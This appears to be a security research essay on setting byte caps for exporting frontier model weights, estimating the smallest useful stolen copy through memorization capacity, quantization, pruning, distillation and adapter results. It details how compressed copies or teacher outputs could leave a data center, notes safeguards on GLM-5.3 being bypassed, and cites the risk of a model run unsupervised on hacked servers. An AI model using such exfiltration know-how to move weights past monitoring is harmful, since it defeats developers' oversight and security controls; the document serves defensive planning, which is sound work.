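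A dense model stored only 1.3 times as much information as an MoE model with 32 experts and the same total parameter count, although the MoE model used only 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token. Li similarly found that the total parameter count of published MoE models predicts their knowledge of obscure facts better than their active parameter count does.

Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded their trained models with GPTQ. The models kept all their facts at 8 bits, but at 4 bits their capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter, a much larger loss than 4-bit rounding usually causes on benchmarks. These models were small and full to capacity, so they had little room for error, and a better rounding method might preserve more. But no method can fit 2 bits of unrelated facts per parameter into a file with fewer than 2 bits per parameter.

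*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization by training models on random text, which has no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. If, for example, a lossless coder can use the trained model's probabilities to store a string in 300 bits, the model has memorized the other 404. As the training data grew, the total number of bits memorized rose and then leveled off.

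Capacity plateaued at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bf16 and 3.83 for models trained in 32-bit numbers, so doubling the file size added only 9 percent to the capacity. Both figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

Two newer experiments use the same approach. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter for adapters trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had small models memorize random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter.

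| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 1,000 presentations | 2.0–2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 100 presentations | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, bf16 | 3.5 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, adapter only | at least 2.0 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

The studies differ in what they count. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the capacity their models spend on grammar and wording, while Morris and colleagues use text that has neither and count every token. The length of training matters too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, and the adapter study for at most 16,000. In that time, an adapter for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned the overall statistics of its largest dataset but no single string well enough to count. Because that run gave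 a reading of zero, the capacity estimate for this model comes from a smaller dataset. Lifar and colleagues call the research on memorization inconclusive and cite conflicting estimates of the most efficient number of bits per weight, one below 2 and another slightly above 3.

None of these experiments measures how much of its capacity an ordinary language model uses. If a trillion-parameter model did hold 2 bits of unrelated facts per parameter, a copy that kept them all would take at least 250 GB. A user might need far fewer facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 1.75 GB.

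### Why a useful copy can be smaller

The rate-distortion bound applies to files that reproduce particular weights, but many different sets of weights compute the same function. In the 8-billion-parameter example model, each feed-forward part has 14,336 internal units. An engineer can put them in any order, as long as the rows and columns of the matrices move with them, and the output stays the same. A file that leaves the order open can save

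$$\log_2(14{,}336!) \approx 177{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

per layer. That is only 22 kB, or 0.001 bits for each of the layer's 176 million feed-forward weights.

Rotational symmetries can save a little more space. In models pruned with a method called SliceGPT, certain rotations of the weights leave the output unchanged, so the file does not need to record the rotation. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) reports that omitting it reduced file size by 3 to 5 percent. Ordinary transformers do not have these particular symmetries.

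Exact symmetries therefore save little. The large savings come from models that have different weights and behave only approximately like the original. A distilled student can match its teacher on many mathematics problems with 6 percent of the parameters, and bounds on storing the teacher's weights do not apply to the student.

In principle, the minimum size for a given behavior is the length of the shortest program that produces it, but nobody can calculate this length in general. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that makes even a useful lower limit impossible to prove. For any given system of proof, there is a length L beyond which nobody can prove that a particular string needs a longer description. L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes.

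A file that compressors fail to shrink may still have a short description. For example, a short secret key can generate gigabytes of numbers that, as far as cryptographers know, no fast program can distinguish from random ones. Trained weights also have a description that no compressor would find, consisting of the training code, the data and the random seed. Someone who had the data and could afford to repeat the training could in principle use it to reproduce the weights.

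The shortest program might take far too long to run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore limits the running time and looks for the program P that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program, which holds the patterns in the data X. The second is the number of bits needed to store the data with the program's help, which covers everything the program cannot predict. For typical datasets, the first term is orders of magnitude smaller than the second, so a model could do without most of the information in a body of text and still predict new text well. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some data need programs whose length grows with the logarithm of the data's size, but this growth is far too slow to give a practical minimum size.

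### Whether skills compress better than facts

Li argues that a model's parameters have to hold both skills and facts. Skills such as reasoning and following instructions are general procedures, and better training can fit them into fewer parameters. Facts have to be stored one by one. If an institution could have been founded in any year from 1500 to 2025, storing the exact year takes 9 bits, and better training can't reduce that number.

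Published models support this view. Small models, including distilled ones, have become much better at reasoning but not at recalling obscure facts. In the most extreme case, reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 parameters produced most of the gain in mathematics that full training did, though the base model probably already had the necessary knowledge.

Some results from rounding are also consistent with this. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues compressed five models to two bits and briefly retrained their scales. All five lost more points on MMLU than they did on average on common-sense tests. Llama-3-8B fell from 65.5 to 55.7 on MMLU and from 74.6 to 70.7 on common sense. MMLU requires more specialized knowledge, but it is also harder, so this comparison does not cleanly separate facts from skills.

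In most other rounding experiments, by contrast, long reasoning fails well before general knowledge does at two or three bits. The two can also move in opposite directions. In ThinkBit, Sukthanker and Cameron trained a two-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B further on general text, and its average on seven standard tests rose from 51.5 to 54.6 while its MATH-500 score fell.

These findings are compatible because a skill that needs few bits can still be easily damaged by rounding. Rounding changes all the weights at once, which harms long chains of reasoning more than short answers about single facts. More training on reasoning often restores the lost skill without increasing the file size, so the file had enough room for it. Lost facts can be restored only if the new training text contains them.

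The evidence therefore favors Li's argument about minimum size, but only for skills that developers can teach with plenty of examples or automatic grading, such as mathematics and short programs. Many valuable capabilities combine skills with specialized facts. Finding security flaws in software, for example, requires reasoning through long programs and knowing how particular systems behave.

Even so, the facts one field requires may take little space. If a specialty involves 10 million unrelated facts of 50 bits each, they take 500 million bits, or 63 MB. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, a model would need 250 million parameters to hold them. Some models still write code well after losing half their experts, which is consistent with this, since much of what they lost was knowledge of other subjects. The size of the reasoning part is harder to estimate, because nobody has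 a way to measure skill in bits, as they do for an invented biography (47.6 bits).

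## Setting an export budget from the smallest useful copy

An export budget protects a capability only if it is smaller than every copy of the model that still has it. For a trillion-parameter model, published results support a cap of roughly 50 GB against theft of the weights themselves. If a small distilled student also counts as a useful copy, the cap falls to 2 or 3 GB, which leaves little room for ordinary work.

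### The procedure

Whoever sets the cap can work through five steps.

1. Name the capability to protect. Choose a test for it, a passing score, and an allowance for retries and further training.
2. List the candidate copies: the file as the developer stores it, rounded and pruned versions, a distilled student and, if the model grew out of a public one, the difference between the two.
3. Test the candidates and take the payload of the smallest one that passes.
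4. Divide it by a safety factor that covers what the tests left out.
5. Set a date for doing all this again.

In symbols, the budget is

$$B = \frac{S_{\min}}{k}$$

where k is the safety factor. If the smallest useful copy takes 280 GB and the safety factor is 6, the budget is 47 GB.

The test has to resemble the real task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a suitable kind of test for hacking ability, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI let each model try ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. One attempt cost about $46 with the best open-weight model and $85 with comparable Claude models. At those prices, testing ten candidate copies ten times each would cost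 less than $10,000, so expense is a poor reason to use perplexity instead.

Only the developer can carry out the third step for an unreleased model, because nobody else has the weights. The developer has to try as hard as a capable thief would, using several rounding methods, several rules for choosing experts, and sample text that suits the capability.

### A trillion-parameter example

The table applies the procedure to a trillion-parameter model, using a safety factor of 6. "Measured" means someone has built and tested a trillion-parameter copy of this size. "Extrapolated" means the evidence comes from smaller models or from easier tests than the ones that matter. "Assumed" means the size is only calculated and nobody has tested such a copy.

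| Smallest copy that counts as useful | Payload | Status | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit file | 2,000 GB | Assumed | 333 GB |
| 4-bit file, as released | 595 GB | Measured | 99 GB |
| 2.25 bits per parameter | 280 GB | Extrapolated | 47 GB |
| 1.47 bits, pruned, rounded and retrained | 185 GB | Extrapolated | 31 GB |
| 1.13 bits | 140 GB | Extrapolated, with large losses | 23 GB |
| 30-billion-parameter student, 4 bits | 15 GB | Assumed | 2.5 GB |

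The first row starts from the wrong file, so the 2.25-bit copy fits easily under its 333 GB cap, even though that cap is only about a sixth of 2,000 GB. The second row is the size of Kimi-K2.5 as Moonshot released it, so that copy's quality is not in doubt.

Two tested copies of Kimi-K2.5 are close in size to the 280 GB row. One takes 294 GB and keeps 94 percent of the general score, and the other takes 310 GB and keeps 98 percent. Nobody has published their results on long software tasks. Larger models seem to keep more of their performance when compressed. When Lee and colleagues applied the same sparse 4-bit format to three models, recovery was 89 percent at 30 billion parameters, 94 percent at 397 billion and 96 percent for Kimi-K2.5. Chowdhury and colleagues found that Mixtral 8x7B, an older and much smaller MoE model, kept 90 percent of its average score at 2.25 bits per expert weight.

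The 185 GB row comes from a model that NVIDIA built for laptops and small workstations. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how NVIDIA cut a 120-billion-parameter model to 74 billion by removing some experts and narrowing others, then trained it on 120 billion tokens to imitate the original. After more training on practical tasks, NVIDIA rounded the experts' weights to about two bits each and trained the model again. The language model's weights take 22.1 GB, or 1.47 bits per original parameter, compared with 240 GB for the original in bf16. At the same rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 185 GB.

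The next table gives some of NVIDIA's scores, along with those of two smaller models.

| Test | Original, 120 billion parameters | Compressed copy, 22.1 GB | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 61.9 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 23.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 71.5 | 66.8 | 48.7 | 36.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 75.6 |
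| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 31.8 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 26.0 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 16.6 |

The compressed copy keeps 82 percent of the original's score on Terminal-Bench and 93 percent on BrowseComp, but only 65 percent on factual recall. For protecting the ability to do long computer tasks, the right row depends on the passing score. If a copy must keep 80 percent of the original's score, the 185 GB copy plausibly passes and the cap is 31 GB. If it must keep 90 percent, the 280 GB row is the better guess and the cap is 47 GB.

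The 140 GB row is much less certain. PrismML's 1-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter model keeps only 18 percent of the original's AIME score, although its 1-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model keeps 89 percent of the original's benchmark average. Results without such training are worse. *BitShare* (2026), which saves space by letting neighboring weights share bits, reports that perplexity reaches ten times the original's at between 1.17 and 1.68 bits per weight for five Llama models, so all five would be past that point at 1.13. Within each of the two Llama generations, the largest model could be compressed the most before reaching it. Compressing a model to this size is possible, since *GSQ* credits an earlier method, QMoE, with compressing trillion-parameter models to less than one bit per weight, but it is unknown whether such a copy can still do difficult work.

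The student row assumes that a 30-billion-parameter model can learn the protected capability from a teacher more than 30 times its size. In mathematics, students of that size come close to teachers smaller than this one, but the gap may be much larger on other tasks. In NVIDIA's table, the company's own 30-billion-parameter model scores 38 percent as high as the larger model on Terminal-Bench, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 72 percent as high. Both are ordinary small models, though, and a student trained only for command-line tasks might do better.

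### What the safety factor has to cover

The factor should cover only what the tests left out. A developer that has already retrained, specialized and tightly packed its candidate copies can use a small factor. The factor of 6 in the example is for a developer that has tested only general-purpose copies in a standard format.

Setting an export budget includes allowing for repair by later training, because a recipient can keep improving a damaged copy for as long as it likes. The gains can be large. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, had four heavily quantized models write their own answers and learn from the original's corrections. At 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight, average recovery rose from 35 to 70 percent on MATH-500 and from 66 to 91 percent on HumanEval.

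A thief doesn't have the original model to provide such corrections, but other sources can partly replace it. When NVIDIA retrained its pruned model, it used text written by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, two models from other developers. It also used reinforcement learning in a simulated environment with many tools, which raised the pruned model's score on one tool-use test from 48 to about 56, above the original's 51. This reinforcement learning requires tasks and a way to grade them, but not the original model.

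Better methods overlap with repair, because much of the recent progress in rounding has come from better training. Zheng and colleagues' results give a rough measure of the combined effect. Their two-bit copy of Qwen3-4B averages 65.0 on nine tests, while the best two-bit copy of Qwen3-8B made with an earlier method averages 60.4, despite having twice as many parameters. Other improvements are smaller. Chowdhury and colleagues changed how bits are divided among experts, and their 11.7 GB copy of Mixtral had the same average score as a 13.1 GB copy with equal bits. A factor of 2 for training and methods together is reasonable if the next review is only a few months away.

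A thief may want only a narrow capability, such as coding, which justifies another factor of 2. Several models still program about as well after losing half their experts. Nobody has shown that a trillion-parameter model can lose half its experts, be quantized to two bits and still be useful, so this factor of 2 is a precaution.

Developers choose formats that a chip can decode while the model runs, but a recipient who unpacks the file only once can accept slow decompression. Perfect coding would shrink a trillion two-bit weights from 250 to 171 GB without extra error, which suggests a factor of about 1.5. Brown and colleagues (January 2026) report 16- to 100-fold compression for such a recipient, which would shrink a 2,000 GB file to between 20 and 125 GB.

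Multiplying the three parts gives

$$k = 2 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 6$$

This is a judgment, and there are reasons to move it in either direction. The savings probably don't multiply fully, since a specialized copy at very few bits has less redundancy for a better code to remove. On the other hand, a cap of 47 GB lies inside the range just mentioned. At the low end of that range, a copy has only 0.16 bits per parameter, and no published test shows that a copy that small can still do long reasoning. Protecting against even that possibility requires a cap below 20 GB.

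### Whether public models set the bar

A stolen copy that is no better than a free download gives its holder very little. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, and the best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

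If recovery on ordinary tests carried over to the index that Raschka used, a copy of Claude Fable 5.2 would have to keep more than 92 percent of its score to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro. A 15 GB student very probably wouldn't keep that much. For a recipient with enough hardware to run the best open models, the student row therefore drops out of the table, and the cap rises from 2.5 GB to 31 or 47 GB.

If a recipient has only a single workstation, the right comparison for a stolen copy is the best public model that fits on that workstation. Even by that comparison, the stolen copy's advantage doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

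But an overall index can understate the gap in the capability that matters. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Earlier in the year, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven on the simulated network attack, though AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Basing a cap on public test scores could therefore mean treating a copy as worthless when it is still well ahead of any model people can download.

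Raschka also notes that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A developer's unreleased model is probably the one most worth stealing, so the relevant gap is the one for that model, which is longer than the published gap.

A lead of a few months can be valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software exploits on its own. A public model with similar abilities appeared about five months later. By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A theft in the first week would have ended their head start, even though the stolen copy would have looked much less remarkable by the autumn.

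The same episode shows that a cap on exporting an old set of weights protects little once a public model can do what the protected model does and will do it for nearly anyone. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks.

The public baseline is therefore most useful for setting the passing score in the first step, separately for each capability and with a long, unpublished test where possible. When a public model passes the test for a capability, that capability comes off the list. The cap should stay in place for the remaining capabilities, because a model that no longer leads public models in hacking may still lead them in, say, biology.

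### Keeping count and choosing a review date

A total budget has to count everything that leaves while the weights are there. If E is the amount that has already left, the remaining budget is

$$B_{\text{left}} = \frac{S_{\min}}{k} - E$$

Suppose a data center has used 30 GB of its 47 GB budget after six months, and new tests then show that a 220 GB copy is good enough. The total budget falls to 37 GB, so only 7 GB remains. The data center should not get a fresh 37 GB, because an intruder could have kept the data sent out before the review. For the same reason, the budgets of all the data centers that hold the model have to add up to B. Ten sites with 47 GB each would let out 470 GB, more than enough for the 280 GB copy.

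The count toward the export budget can restart when the developer replaces the model with one trained from scratch, because pieces of the old weights don't help reconstruct the new ones. A new fine-tune of the same base doesn't justify a restart. In a proposal for upload limits published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt also suggests periodically reordering the model's internal units. This leaves the model's behavior unchanged but makes pieces copied at different times hard to fit together.

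The budget also has to leave room for legitimate output. At one to two bits per token, 47 GB holds between 190 and 380 billion tokens of compressed text. OpenAI's estimated output of 1 TB of text per day is about 250 billion tokens, which would use up the budget in 18 to 36 hours. But if the model is unreleased and a company's researchers take a billion tokens a day out of the protected environment, the budget lasts six months to a year.

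Greenblatt lists several ways to use less of the export budget. The data center never needs to send a user's prompt back. When the model writes several drafts, only the chosen one has to leave, and intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily can work in a neighboring facility with its own upload limit, so most of what they read never reaches the outside world.

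Reviewing the cap every three months seems sensible at the current pace of progress. The first version of PrismML's Bonsai 2 solved no DeepSWE tasks, but about two months later a second version of the same size nearly matched the original model. Open models have also been closing gaps of three to seven months. Events such as a new compression method that works at very large sizes, the leak of a base model, or a public model passing the test should trigger an earlier review. Better compression lowers the cap, while better public models can raise it.

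A better compression method matters only until the weights leave the environment or the developer retires them, because it can't recover information missing from an incomplete copy. A thief can start repairing the copy by training it even years after the theft, although public models will probably have overtaken it by then.

### What a byte cap cannot stop

A cap that blocks every useful copy of the full weights can still let a capability out in smaller forms. If the protected model was built from a public or leaked one, a thief may need only the difference between the two. For example, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to the developer Z.ai, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training," meaning training after the base model was finished. GLM-5.2 was already public, so if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, a thief would have needed only the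 changes.

For a trillion-parameter model, storing the difference from the public weights at one bit per parameter takes 125 GB, which a 47 GB cap would block. An adapter can be far smaller. A rank-16 adapter is about half a percent of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the same share of a 2,000 GB model is 10 GB. A developer that builds on public weights therefore has to include the difference among its candidate copies, and will often find that no workable cap is small enough to block it.

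The teacher model's answers also fit within the export budget. By a rough estimate, all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to one operation by Alibaba would compress to between 19 and 38 GB. These answers leave as ordinary responses to customers, so stopping them takes measures other than counting bytes.

A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying equipment out of the building, and the 280 GB copy fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Greenblatt's full proposal therefore includes a data center with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves. He also warns that an intruder could leave the weights in place and run the model unsupervised on the hacked servers. He thinks this would probably be considerably less bad than theft but could still cause huge problems, and he guesses that defenders could make it hard for an intruder to do this without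 eventually being detected.

Despite these gaps, a byte cap still makes theft harder. Without one, an intruder can copy the developer's own file and needs no computing power. Lee and colleagues needed 28 hours on eight of NVIDIA's fastest processors to make the 373 GB sparse version of Kimi-K2.5. NVIDIA's pruning and first round of retraining took 128 processors about 64 hours, or 8,200 processor hours, for a model with an eighth as many parameters. An intruder who has to run a job like that inside the victim's data center is much easier to notice than one who copies a file.

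A cap can help even when it is larger than the smallest useful copy. A 280 GB copy makes up 5.6 percent of the traffic if 5,000 GB leaves the data center during a model's working life, but 56 percent if only 500 GB leaves. Greenblatt argues that an intruder would find it hard to take over a large share of outgoing data for long without anyone noticing, so each reduction in total output adds some protection. Limits on the transfer rate, such as those Anthropic uses, can then give defenders time to respond.

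A low total also leaves defenders with less to inspect. A budget of 47 GB over six months is about 260 MB per day. A company can keep a complete record of that much data, require nearly all of it to be text in a known format, and have people or other AI systems examine whatever doesn't fit. It could not do the same with several terabytes a day of mixed traffic.
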